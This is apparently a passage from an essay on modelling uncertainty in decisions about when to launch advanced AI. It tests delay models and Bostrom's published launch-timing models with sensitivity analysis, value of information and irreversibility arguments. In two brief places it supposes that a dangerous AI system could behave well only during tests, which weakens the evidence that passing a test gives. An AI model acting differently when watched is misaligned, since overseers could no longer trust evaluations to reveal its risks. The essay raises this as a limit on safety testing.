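Compounding widens the difference between the summaries. If two equal-sized economies grew for 20 years at the mean rates, 5.8% in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, Agent World's output would end up about 2.1 times Tool World's. At the median rates, 4.6% and 2.0%, it would be about 1.7 times. The mean of the ratios across the runs is 3.55, because each extra percentage point of growth adds more to final output than the one before. In some runs Agent World's economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's, and a single run with a ratio of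 1,000 adds 1 to the average of 1,000 runs.

In most runs, AI agents make the economy much less than "3.6 times larger", but a minister who hears that figure could easily take it for the likely outcome. The median is the better guide to a typical run, and the mean to expected output. But the mean depends heavily on a few runs with extreme combinations of guessed parameters, which are the runs least likely to describe a possible economy. All the figures assume that developers have made the AI agents safe, so they measure the value of Agent World if it goes well.

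A government may not want to maximise expected output. An extra trillion dollars presumably does less good in a society that is already a hundred times richer, so the explosive runs would count for less than they do in mean output. Sytsma allows for this by varying the planner's attitude to risk. Depending on that attitude, Tool World would need benefits from outside the model, such as greater safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times today's annual output to make up for forgoing Agent World until 2045.

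## When does leaving out the uncertainty change which strategy looks best?

A planner choosing between strategies needs their ranking more than their scores. Suppose the delay model omits a danger that comes after a successful launch, such as a war over the new technology, and the world has an 80% chance of avoiding it whatever the launch date. The true chance of a good outcome is then 58.7% for a five-year wait instead of the model's 73.4%, and 48% for an immediate launch instead of 60%. The model overstated both chances by the same proportion, so the five-year wait is still the better choice.

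Environmental modellers face the same situation. A forecast for a lake or a river is often so uncertain that the range for each policy is much wider than the gap between policies, which seems to make the model useless for choosing. Reichert and Borsuk (2005), in *Does high forecast uncertainty preclude effective decision support?*, conclude that the difference between two policies may be much less uncertain than the forecast for either. The reason is in the formula for the variance of a difference, where A and B are the scores of two strategies:

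Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If the same errors push both scores up or down together, the covariance is large and removes most of the variance.

The effect of the rate of safety progress, s, partly cancels in this way when a planner compares waiting five years with waiting ten. Raising s from half to twice its original value increases the five-year wait's score by 16 percentage points, but increases its lead over the ten-year wait only from 2 points to 8. With R and h at their original values, the five-year wait scores higher than the ten-year wait at every value of s.

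Errors in R, the risk of disaster from launching now, don't cancel out when the planner compares a five-year wait with an immediate launch. If R is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the score falls by 13 points for the five-year wait and by 40 for the immediate launch. The gap between the two scores changes by 27 points, about twice as much as the score for the five-year wait.

Random differences between runs also affect a ranking less than a score. *Ordinal Optimization* (2013), in the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science, describes a method that relies on noisy measurements giving the correct order sooner than they give precise estimates. With 100 random histories for each strategy, the delay model would rank the five-year wait above the immediate launch about 98 times in 100, even though each score would still have a margin of error of nine or ten points. But running more histories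 would not correct a wrong value of R or h.

### Halving and doubling the inputs

A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs and records how much the result or the ranking moves. The table shows the effect of halving and doubling each parameter of the delay model in turn, then of making two harmful changes together. For R, this means halving and doubling the value itself, which is a harsher test than halving and doubling its odds.

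| Inputs | Launch now | Wait five years | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values (R = 0.4, s = 0.2, h = 0.03) | 60.0% | 73.4% | 70.1% |
| R = 0.2 | 80.0% | 79.7% | 72.1% |
| R = 0.8 | 20.0% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| s = 0.1 | 60.0% | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| s = 0.4 | 60.0% | 81.4% | 73.5% |
| h = 0.015 | 60.0% | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| h = 0.06 | 60.0% | 63.2% | 51.9% |
| s = 0.1 and h = 0.06 | 60.0% | 56.1% | 46.8% |

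Changing any one input never makes launching immediately clearly better than waiting five years, though halving R makes the two almost equal. Combining slow progress with a high hazard does make launching immediately better, which an analyst who changed one input at a time would miss. The choice between waiting five years and waiting ten is more sensitive, since halving h or doubling R alone makes ten years better.

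An analyst can also work out how wrong an input must be before the order of the strategies changes. With the other inputs unchanged, an immediate launch beats a five-year wait when R is below 0.20, s is below 0.056 or h is above 0.070. The original value would have to be wrong by a factor of 3.6 for s, or 2.3 for h. Ten years beats five when R is above 0.55 or h is below 0.021. That threshold for h is about 1.5 times smaller than the original 0.03, so a planner who insists on five years rather than ten is claiming to know the yearly risk of a world catastrophe to better than a factor of 1.5, and I doubt anyone does.

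"Wait for a while" is a much sturdier finding than "wait five years". At the start, waiting reduces the launch risk at a rate of R × s a year. It also exposes the good outcome that an immediate launch might have brought, which has probability 1 − R, to the hazard h. Some delay is therefore better than none whenever R × s is greater than h × (1 − R), or equivalently whenever

s × R / (1 − R) > h

With the original numbers, the left side is 0.133, which is 4.4 times h. The term R / (1 − R) is the odds of disaster at an immediate launch. If any two of the three inputs (the odds, s and h) are off by a factor of two in the direction that favors launching at once, the combined error is a factor of four and some delay is still best. If all three inputs are off by that much in that direction, the combined error is a factor of eight and launching at once is best. Suppose each input is typically off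 by a factor of two, independently of the others. By the square-root rule, the combined error is then typically a factor of 3.3, and the chance that it exceeds 4.4 in the direction that favors launching at once is about 11%.

The same algebra gives the best wait, which can lie between the options in the table. When R is 0.2, a wait of about two years has an 81.6% chance of a good outcome, better than either of the two near-equal strategies. When progress is slow and the hazard is high, the best wait is about eight months. It beats an immediate launch by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the finding still holds but makes little difference.

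### What a wrong ranking costs

A change in the ranking matters only as much as the gap between the strategies. If R is really 0.2, a planner who waits five years instead of launching now loses 0.3 percentage points. If h is really 0.015, waiting five years instead of ten costs 2.3 points. But a planner who launched at once when R was really 0.8 would give up 46 points compared with waiting ten years. (The score of whichever strategy comes top also tends to be too high, because errors in its favour helped to put it there.)

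The value of including uncertainty weighs such losses by their probability. Call the strategy that looks best with point values d₀, and the strategy with the highest average result over the full distributions d*. Then

value of including uncertainty = E[G(d*)] − E[G(d₀)]

where both averages use the full distributions. The value is never negative, and it is zero if both methods pick the same strategy.

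Max Henrion developed the measure in a 1982 dissertation. Morgan and Henrion's *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know* (2012) connects it to Bayesian decision theory, which represents ignorance with subjective probabilities. Henrion's *Catching a plane example and EVIU* illustrates it with a traveller deciding when to leave home for an early flight. If the drive, the walk from the car park and the time needed at the gate all take their median values, the traveller needs 80 minutes, and leaving any earlier wastes sleep. But a traveller who allows 80 minutes misses the plane about half the time. Once the model includes the uncertainty, the best time to leave is about 110 minutes before departure.

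In the delay model, the value of including the uncertainty depends on which single number the modeller would otherwise use. The planner thought the yearly hazard h was 1% with probability 0.40, 3% with probability 0.35 and 10% with probability 0.25. A modeller who enters the most likely value, 1%, finds that a ten-year wait is best, with a score of 85.6%. But averaged over all three hazards, ten years scores 67.5% and five years scores 71.1%, so including the uncertainty is worth 3.6 percentage points to this modeller. A modeller who enters the median, 3%, or the mean, about 4%, already chooses five years, so including the uncertainty is worth nothing when the options are zero, five and ten years.

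### When the average is enough

In some problems, a planner can ignore uncertainty and still make the best choice, a property economists call certainty equivalence. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) considers a planner who acts over several periods and learns more as time passes. It shows that, under some conditions, the best first step is the same as if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. Herbert Simon had published a similar result in 1956.

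Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, set out the conditions. The planner's payoff must be quadratic, which means that losses grow with the square of the distance from a target. The equations that carry the system from one period to the next must be linear, the random shocks must follow a bell curve, and the planner must know the model. A one-step case shows why the squares matter. If a planner picks a number a to match an unknown x, and loses (a − x)², the average loss is

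E[(a − x)²] = (a − E[x])² + Var(x)

The planner can remove the first term by choosing a = E[x], but no choice affects the second term. So uncertainty makes the planner worse off without changing the best action. Hansen and Sargent find the same result in the general case.

The delay model has certainty equivalence for R because its result is linear in R at every length of wait. A planner who is uncertain only about R can therefore find the best fixed wait by entering R's mean, whatever its distribution.

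But s and h multiply the number of years the planner waits, so uncertainty about them is uncertainty about how much each year of waiting changes the outcome. Central banks have faced the same problem. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, recounts that policy models had generally included only random shocks that add to the outcome, so uncertainty about future shocks did not affect which policy was best in those models. In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed that uncertainty about a policy's effect changes which policy is best.

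Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, derives the size of the change for a bank that raises interest rates to bring inflation back to target. If the bank knows how much inflation falls for each point on the interest rate, it should offset the whole shock. If it doesn't, a bigger rise in rates also makes future inflation more variable, and the bank should do only a fraction g of what it would otherwise do:

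g = 1 / (1 + v²)

v is the standard deviation of the policy's effect divided by its mean. At v = 0.5 the bank should do 80% as much as it would if the effect were certain, and at v = 1 half as much. The formula assumes that the bank's uncertainty about the policy's effect is unrelated to its uncertainty about the rest of the economy. Martin also considers situations that may call for a stronger response.

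The delay model gives a similar result, though its payoff is not quadratic. If s is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, then v is 0.5 and the best wait falls from 5.6 years to 5.1. A planner who ignored the uncertainty and waited 5.6 years would reduce the chance of a good outcome by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because that chance barely changes near its peak.

Ignoring uncertainty is more dangerous when a small difference can produce a large loss. Missing a flight by one minute is much worse than arriving one minute early, so a traveller should allow more time than the median journey takes. Similarly, a safety method would fail if it were ready a month after the launch it was meant for.

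Rare, extreme values cause a similar problem. The online notes *Certainty equivalence* give an example in which an unknown W is almost always −1 but occasionally very large. If W is −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%, its mean is 0. A planner must choose −1 or +1, and the loss is the distance between the choice and W. If the planner replaces W with its mean, the choices look equally good, since each is one unit from 0. But the average loss is 1 for choosing −1 and 2.96 for choosing +1, so a planner who chooses +1 nearly triples the average loss.

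### The value of finding out

A planner who uses a single number can make the right choice today and still not see how much they would gain by learning more. Suppose R is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. Its mean is 0.4, the original point value. A five-year wait is still the best of the three fixed strategies, with a 73.4% chance of a good outcome, so including the uncertainty does not improve the choice.

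Now suppose that tests could reveal R before the planner commits to a strategy.

| True value of R | Launch now | Wait five years | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 82.9% | 73.1% |
| 0.7 | 30.0% | 63.9% | 67.1% |

The planner would launch at once if R turned out to be 0.1 and wait ten years if it turned out to be 0.7. The average of 90.0% and 67.1% is 78.5%, so the tests are worth 5.1 percentage points. They are worth that much even though they would never lead the planner to wait five years, which was the best choice without them. In general,

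value of information = E[best G after learning] − best E[G] without learning

This gain does not depend on any dislike of risk. The planner with the tests is neutral towards risk, since only the average chance of a good outcome counts, and still gains 5.1 points. Health economists typically assume a risk-neutral decision-maker too, because they count every year of healthy life equally, whoever receives it. *How Uncertainty Matters Under Risk Neutrality* (Glynn and Lomas, 2023) examines why uncertainty can matter even to such a decision-maker.

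Real tests make mistakes, and their value falls quickly as their error rate rises. A test that identifies the true R 90% of the time raises the average result to 75.8%, a gain of 2.4 points, but one that is right 80% of the time gains only 0.3 points. A test helps only to the extent that it can change what the planner does. After a reassuring result from the weaker test, there is still a one-in-five chance that R is 0.7, so the planner does slightly better to wait five years than to launch. After a worrying result, waiting ten years beats waiting five by only about half a point.

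For the same reason, the parameter that affects the score most may not be the most useful one to study. The table reuses the pairs of values from the test of Jensen's inequality and limits the choice to zero, five or ten years.

| Uncertain parameter | Change in the score of a five-year wait | Value of learning the parameter first |
|---|---|---|
| R: 0.2 or 0.6 | 13 points | 0.6 points |
| s: 0.1 or 0.3 | 13 points | 0 |
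| h: 0.01 or 0.05 | 15 points | 2.2 points |

Learning s is worth nothing because waiting five years is the best of the three strategies at both values of s. Learning h is worth the most, since a planner would wait ten years if the hazard is 1% and five if it is 5%. An analyst who looked only at how far each input moves the score would consider all three inputs about equally important.

Felli and Hazen proposed this measure in the late 1990s, under the name "expected value of partial perfect information". According to *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025), it has since developed mostly within medical decision-making, and engineers and environmental scientists have made little use of it.

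### A launch cannot be undone

Learning matters most when one of the options is irreversible. A planner who waits can still launch next year, but can't take back a dangerous system after launching it. An investor does best to hold back from an irreversible, all-or-nothing investment if its future benefits are uncertain and the investor may learn more, even when waiting has a cost. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) traces this result to two papers from 1974, one by Arrow and Fisher and one by Henry.

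Learning R before choosing when to launch can reverse a ranking based on averages. When progress is slow (s = 0.1) and the hazard is high (h = 0.06), launching now gives a 60% chance of a good outcome, compared with 56.1% for waiting five years. Suppose again that R is either 0.1 or 0.7, and that tests will reveal which after one year. If R is 0.1, the planner launches as soon as the results arrive and has an 85.7% chance of a good outcome. If R is 0.7, the planner waits until year five and has a 42.6% chance. The average is 64.1%, so waiting for the tests beats launching now by four points.

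Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives a rule for such cases. An irreversible project should go ahead only when the loss from deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. If the tests take two years, the average is 62.0%, which is still better than launching now. A two-year wait without tests would give only 59.6%. If the tests take three years, the average is 60.0%, and waiting is no longer better than launching now.

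The original delay model includes none of this, and its only strategies are waits of a fixed length. To find out whether tests are worth waiting for, a modeller has to add the strategy "wait for the results, then decide" and give R a distribution, because if R has a single value, there is nothing to learn from the tests.

Economists have found exceptions to the irreversibility effect when the investor can choose any amount to invest and benefits are nonlinear. Narain and colleagues argue that the true exceptions are "somewhat special" and that earlier work overstated how often the effect fails. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one of these exceptions, the case of a decision-maker who is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

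A more practical limit for the planner of an AI launch is that waiting is only partly reversible. A catastrophe during the wait cannot be undone either, and in the example, that risk makes three years too long to wait for the tests.

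## What happens to published strategy models when their numbers are changed?

Bostrom published the equations and inputs behind his models of when to launch superintelligence, so anyone can change a number and run them again. Some changes have almost no effect, while others change the answer from "launch now" to "wait ten years". All the models take a person-affecting perspective, which means they count the years of life of people alive now and leave out everyone who might be born later.

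### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares an immediate launch with no launch at all. Without superintelligence, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it still increases average remaining life when

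(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

Both inputs are rough. Bostrom subtracted the world's median age, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounded the result to 40. The 40 is probably low, because people who have survived to 30 can expect, on average, to live past 73. The 1,400 years is one divided by a yearly death rate of 0.07%. He gives a range of 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which would mean 2,000 to 1,250 years. When a reader called the figure arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk.

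The table shows how the limit responds to changes in the inputs, one at a time.

| Change | Highest risk at which launching adds to average remaining life |
|---|---|
| None (40 years become 1,400) | 97.1% |
| 40 years become 700 | 94.3% |
| 40 years become 2,800 | 98.6% |
| 50 years become 1,400 | 96.4% |
| 40 years become 60 | 33.3% |
| Only one survivor in ten gets 1,400 years, the others 40 | 77.3% |
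| Only one survivor in a hundred gets 1,400 years, the others 40 | 25.4% |

Halving the 1,400 years barely moves the limit, mostly because the limit is so close to 100%. But the smallest chance of survival that makes a launch worthwhile doubles, from 2.9% to 5.7%. For the limit to fall to 20%, life after a launch would have to average 50 years, 28 times shorter than the assumed 1,400. No plausible error in the death rate of 20-year-olds is that large. The limit falls that far only if superintelligence fails to stop ageing, or if few people receive the treatment.

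Bostrom himself includes the 60-year case, in which ageing remains unsolved. The two rows about unequal access respond to a reader who asked why assume that everyone would get the longer life when only the very rich might. A modeller who enters 1,400 as an average for the whole population makes that assumption without stating it.

The simplest model also values a failed launch at zero years. Another reader objected that a failure could be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If one failure in four made life as bad for 1,400 years as a success would make it good, the limit would be 77.7%. Bostrom points out an error in the other direction, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. The limit applies to the probability of extinction, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher.

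Bostrom also denies that the calculation makes a 97% risk "acceptable". He says it shows only that average life expectancy goes up, and that it leaves out how people feel about gambling with their lives and how the gains and losses fall on different people.

### How long to wait

The next model lets the planner delay the launch while safety improves. If the launch comes after t years, average remaining life is

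E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀ t)) / m₀ + exp(−m₀ t) × (1 − p₀ exp(−r t)) / m₁

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years that follow a successful launch, multiplied by the delay model's G(t) with ordinary deaths in place of world catastrophes. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of extinction from launching today is p₀, and r is the rate of safety progress. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105.

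Bostrom derives the best launch date from this formula. His result can be rearranged into a simpler rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The launch level is 18.6% if progress is 10% a year, 31.8% if it is 5%, and 9.8% if it is 20%. The starting risk p₀ does not appear in the rule and affects only how long it takes to reach the launch level, so a planner who could measure the current risk directly would not need to know p₀.

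The next table gives the best wait for two starting risks when one input is halved or doubled. When that input is the starting risk, the change applies to its odds.

| Change | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None (10% progress a year) | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Odds of disaster halved | launch now | 5.5 years |
| Odds of disaster doubled | 5.5 years | 12.1 years |
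| 5% progress a year | launch now | 8.8 years |
| 20% progress a year | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 700 years of life after a launch | 11 months | 9.7 years |
| 2,800 years of life after a launch | 6 months | 9.2 years |
| 80 years of life without a launch | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |
| 20 years of life without a launch | launch now | 4.3 years |

The 1,400-year figure that critics called arbitrary hardly affects the results here either, but the 40-year figure matters a great deal because it sets the yearly death rate and so the harm done by waiting. At a starting risk of 20%, three of the eight changes eliminate the wait and three others extend it to between three and seven years. At a starting risk of 50%, some waiting is best in every row.

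The reversals at 20% reflect small differences in score. Launching at once gives an average of 1,120 years of life, and the best wait, eight months, adds less than one year. A five-year wait gives 1,094 years, only 2.4% below the best, and cuts the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 12%. A government would consider these three strategies very different, but their scores are so close that a planner could reasonably choose among them for even a slight reason outside the model.

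One of the waiting times Bostrom published is wrong. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, his table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4. The neighbouring cell, for a risk of 80%, correctly gives 14.3, so this is probably a copying error. A reader of this much-debated paper found it by rebuilding the model, which was possible because the equations were public.

As long as safety work makes progress, rerunning the model each year does not postpone the launch forever. If the recommended wait is three years today, it will be two years when someone runs the model again next year, because the risk entered will be lower. Another reader had suspected that it would still be three years, since the model counts only the people alive at the time. Bostrom describes a more realistic way for delay to become endless, in which the people who control the launch are always healthy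 enough to prefer waiting and newcomers who feel the same keep replacing them.

### How many people die while the world waits

The best wait is very sensitive to the yearly death rate, which is 2.5% in the model. With a world population of roughly 8.2 billion, that rate would mean about 205 million deaths a year. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the population.

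The discrepancy arises because the model gives everyone the same 2.5% risk of death every year. This produces the correct average of 40 more years of life, but most real deaths come late in life, so the model's number of deaths in the next few years is more than three times too high.

The best launch date depends on those next few years because, at each moment, the planner compares the safety gained by waiting a little longer with the deaths in the meantime. At a death rate of 0.76% a year, a planner following the rule above launches when the risk has fallen to 6.1%, which takes about 11 years from a starting risk of 20%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, and at 1% a year the best wait is 8.6 years. The best wait is therefore closer to nine or ten years than to the eight months in the published table.

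A healthy 20-year-old is an extreme example, because they already have the low death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch. Waiting another year adds nothing to their risk of death, but the model applies the same 2.5% penalty to them as to everyone else.

A defender of the higher rate could include other dangers that might kill people before a launch, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a breakdown of order, which Bostrom mentions in his replies to readers. These would have to add about 1.7 percentage points a year to bring the total to 2.5%. Some people believe the danger is that great, but a planner who relies on that estimate should enter it as a separate input, where others can dispute it.

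### How much later years count

The results so far give every future year of life equal weight. Bostrom also runs the models with a 3% discount rate, which makes each year count about 3% less than the year before it. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth 32.6 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without superintelligence are worth 18.2. In the now-or-never choice, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%.

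That single preference affects the result far more than any uncertain medical fact. It also helps explain Bostrom's answer to a reader who said that, with a lifespan of a million or a billion years, the model would recommend an immediate launch at all but extreme settings. He replied that this is not true of the later models, which include discounting and give each additional year of life slightly less value. His reply holds at a 3% discount rate, where replacing 1,400 years with a billion raises the limit only from 44% to 45%.

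Adding the discount rate changes waiting times mainly where safety progress is slow. Bostrom's tables cover seven starting risks, from 1% to 99%, and seven rates of progress, from none to 99% a year. Discounting turns six of the 19 "launch as soon as possible" entries into long waits or "never". For example, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the advice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If progress is 50% a year or faster, discounting changes the waits by weeks at most.

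Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. That is hard to reconcile with his table for 3%, the rate he calls medium. With the copying error corrected, four of the 49 combinations call for waiting at least 29 years or never launching when there is no discounting, and twelve do at 3%. Whether twelve in 49 is "rarely" depends on how likely those combinations are, and a grid gives no probabilities, unlike the bands in EleutherAI's charts, which hold 85% of the sampled runs.

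A modeller must also decide how good life after a launch would be. If each year would be twice as good as a year today, a case Bostrom considers, the limit in the now-or-never choice rises from 44% to 72% at a 3% discount rate. The quality of later life can also reverse the effect of the discount rate. When life is equally good before and after a launch, an impatient planner waits longer, because the danger is immediate and the reward lies centuries away. If life afterwards is much better, the same planner launches sooner to reach it. With 10% progress a year, the formulas give a reversal when later life is about 23% better than life today. A modeller who doesn't know whether life after superintelligence would be 10% or 50% better therefore can't tell whether impatience is a reason to launch sooner or later.

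The error in the death rate matters less in this version, because the prospect of a better life is a separate reason to hurry. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress, the published advice is to launch at once. Correcting the death rate changes the advice to waiting a little over two years.

Dislike of risk, by contrast, lengthens the best wait. Few people would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, so Bostrom adds a standard formula in which each further year of life is worth a little less than the one before. He bases the rate of decline on studies of how people value length of life. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, at which point launching still carries a 20.6% risk of killing everyone.

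### Phases of safety progress

Bostrom doubts that safety improves at a steady rate. Researchers should learn much faster when they can study a finished system than when they can only guess what it will be like, then slow down once they have solved the easier problems. Another model therefore divides the time after the system is built into phases. In the first scenario, safety work removes risk at 70% a year for 0.3 years, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% a year for five more years, and at 2% a year from then on. The planner chooses how long to pause before launching the system.

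Most of the recommended pauses last months or a few years. The practical advice, summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then hold it back briefly while safety work is most productive.

The durations of those pauses come almost directly from the inputs. In the first scenario, the phases end after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, and the best pause is either zero or one of those three durations, depending on the starting risk. Across all eight of Bostrom's scenarios and seven starting risks, the best pause is longer than zero in 44 of the 56 cases, and in 32 of those it ends exactly when a phase ends. It makes sense to stop waiting when progress suddenly slows, but the modeller decided when it slows, and nobody has ever timed such a phase. If the second phase lasted two years instead of one, many of the 1.3-year pauses would presumably become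 2.3 years.

The rates of progress within the phases matter too. The second scenario differs from the first only in the third phase, where progress is 10% a year instead of 5%. Doubling this rate lengthens the pause from 1.3 years to 4.1 when the starting risk is 50%, but changes nothing for the other six starting risks. An analyst who tested the model only at a starting risk of 20% would conclude that the rate had no effect.

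The reason for pausing late still holds when the numbers change. If researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system, a month of delay at that point adds more safety than a month earlier or much later. This depends on the order of the rates, not their exact values. The case for hurrying beforehand is weaker because it also assumes that the burst of progress will be just as large when researchers have had less time to prepare. The model makes this assumption when the planner can also shorten the development period, and in one scenario with a starting risk of 20%, the recommended launch is 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

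Medical progress could also change the answer, even without a launch. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that within five years cuts age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and face the same risk of death as they do today in less than ten. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he treats safety progress in great detail. This is a fair objection, because a single probability for the breakthrough would be easy to add and could matter more than most of the inputs he varies. In a reply to a different reader, Bostrom says that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts this as another reason to make any pause late.

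His last model lets the planner test the system and respond to the results. The planner initially considers risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. The system takes a new test each time safety work removes another fifth of the remaining risk, and it fails with a probability equal to the current risk. If the first test comes after one such reduction, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass then lowers the planner's estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

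This makes the best strategy a rule for responding to evidence, as in the delay model with tests. Bostrom finds that testing raises the expected result in every scenario. But how much the planner learns depends on the assumed link between failing a test and causing a catastrophe. A dangerous system that could behave well during tests would pass more often than the model assumes, so a pass would be weaker evidence of safety. Bostrom adds that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

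### Whose interests count

Most of the criticism concerns the models' person-affecting perspective, which none of these changes alters. Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the models leave out the concern that he and many other people have for future generations. He also doubts that people want what the formula maximises. He writes that an average person, asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is his guess, not a survey result, but the formula's assumption about what people want has no better evidence.

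A reader measured how much the perspective matters by rerunning the waiting model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% safety progress, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect 1,008 years of life, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Every "launch now" result in Bostrom's first table of waiting times becomes a wait of at least four years. The reader calls the method crude, and it has the obvious fault of making people wait even when there is no safety progress.

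A more direct test puts a value on the future and calculates the best date with the model. Suppose extinction would end the lives of people now alive and also destroy a future worth some multiple of the 1,400 years that each of them hopes to gain. The table assumes that this future is equally good with or without superintelligence, and that nothing else threatens it during the wait.

| Value of the future beyond people alive now, compared with their 1,400 years each | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait (20% risk today, 10% progress a year) |
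|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 8 months |
| One tenth | 88.3% | 1.4 years |
| Equal | 48.6% | 7 years |
| Ten times | 8.8% | 28 years |

Halving the 1,400 years changed the first limit by three percentage points and the wait by three months. Counting later generations as heavily as the living halved the limit and made the wait ten times as long. Someone who values the long future far above the present would set the limit lower still and wait even longer. Bostrom cites his own 2003 paper, in which even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

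Bostrom does not deny any of this. In reply to readers, he says that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each get some votes, and thinks it useful to work out what each member would want before combining them. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, since they spend much more on the current population than on preventing climate change.

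Bostrom's critics accept that people care less about the distant future than about their own families. They object that the model assumes people don't mind if humanity ends, which is very different. In the table, the conclusion changes a great deal well before future people count for more than present ones, which supports the critics on the size of the effect. The table does not show how much weight future people should get. One reader who sided with Bostrom cited a survey in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The same reader stressed that delay has real victims, including the readers' own parents.

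Bostrom thinks that care for relatives gives people reasons to want both a later and an earlier launch, and that these roughly cancel out. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who have more to lose, but grandchildren may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive, so it gives no weight to the grandchildren that today's children hope to have.

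People alive now would also prefer different launch dates. In the waiting model, at a starting risk of 20%, someone with 20 years left to live would launch at once, while someone with 60 years left would wait four years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier date, and that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off should too. A modeller who enters an average of 40 years leaves these differences out.

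Haggstrom would settle such conflicts by consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees, and he faults the paper for never mentioning consent. This requirement cannot be added to the formula as another number, because it concerns who may take the risk, not how large the risk is. Bostrom replies to a similar complaint from a reader that an analyst can work out how a choice would affect various people's interests without claiming the right to make it for them.

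His paper states that it does not by itself support any particular policy, and he advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers. Haggstrom thinks this avoids responsibility for conclusions that favour speed, and worries that policymakers will take them literally. Haggstrom has some grounds for this, because the paper opens and closes by comparing superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition, without repeating that the comparison holds only if the patient's own survival is all that matters.

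## What if the equations are wrong as well as the numbers?

In the delay model, nobody else can launch first. Suppose there is also a careless rival whose hazard of launching is 0.1 per year and whose launch would go well only 30% of the time. The chance of a good outcome then falls from 73.4% to 55.6% for a five-year wait, and from 70.1% to 42.6% for a ten-year wait. Launching at once still gives 60%, so it goes from the worst of the three strategies to the best. If the wait can be any length, the best one falls from 5.6 years to 1.4.

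Leaving out the rival is a structural error, a mistake in the model itself rather than in its numbers. An analyst who draws 10,000 sets of values for R, s and h gets 10,000 results that all assume there is no rival. The results may vary widely, but their spread doesn't reveal the omission. Setting the hazard h to about 0.083 would reproduce all three scores to within a point and a half, but an analyst who estimates h from wars and pandemics has no reason to choose that value. Even with that value, the analyst would miss the most useful policy, a treaty with the rival, because the model cannot represent it.

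A wrong curve can be just as hard to notice. In the delay model, the launch risk falls from 40% to 32.7% after one year and 26.8% after two. If no research before launch could remove 15 of those 40 points, and the other 25 shrank by 29% a year, the risk would be 32.7% after one year and 27.6% after two. No realistic test could distinguish 26.8% from 27.6%, so two years of data would support both curves equally well. After ten years, however, the launch risk is 5.4% on the first curve and 15.8% on the second.

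An equation can also hold for years and then fail. Safety work might remove 18% of the remaining risk each year as long as researchers can tell whether a method has worked. If later systems behave well only during tests, the old rate is weak evidence of how much safety work reduces the risk from them, even if it was measured carefully.

### The curve in the AI 2027 model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying timelines model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizons until it reached the length that the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need.

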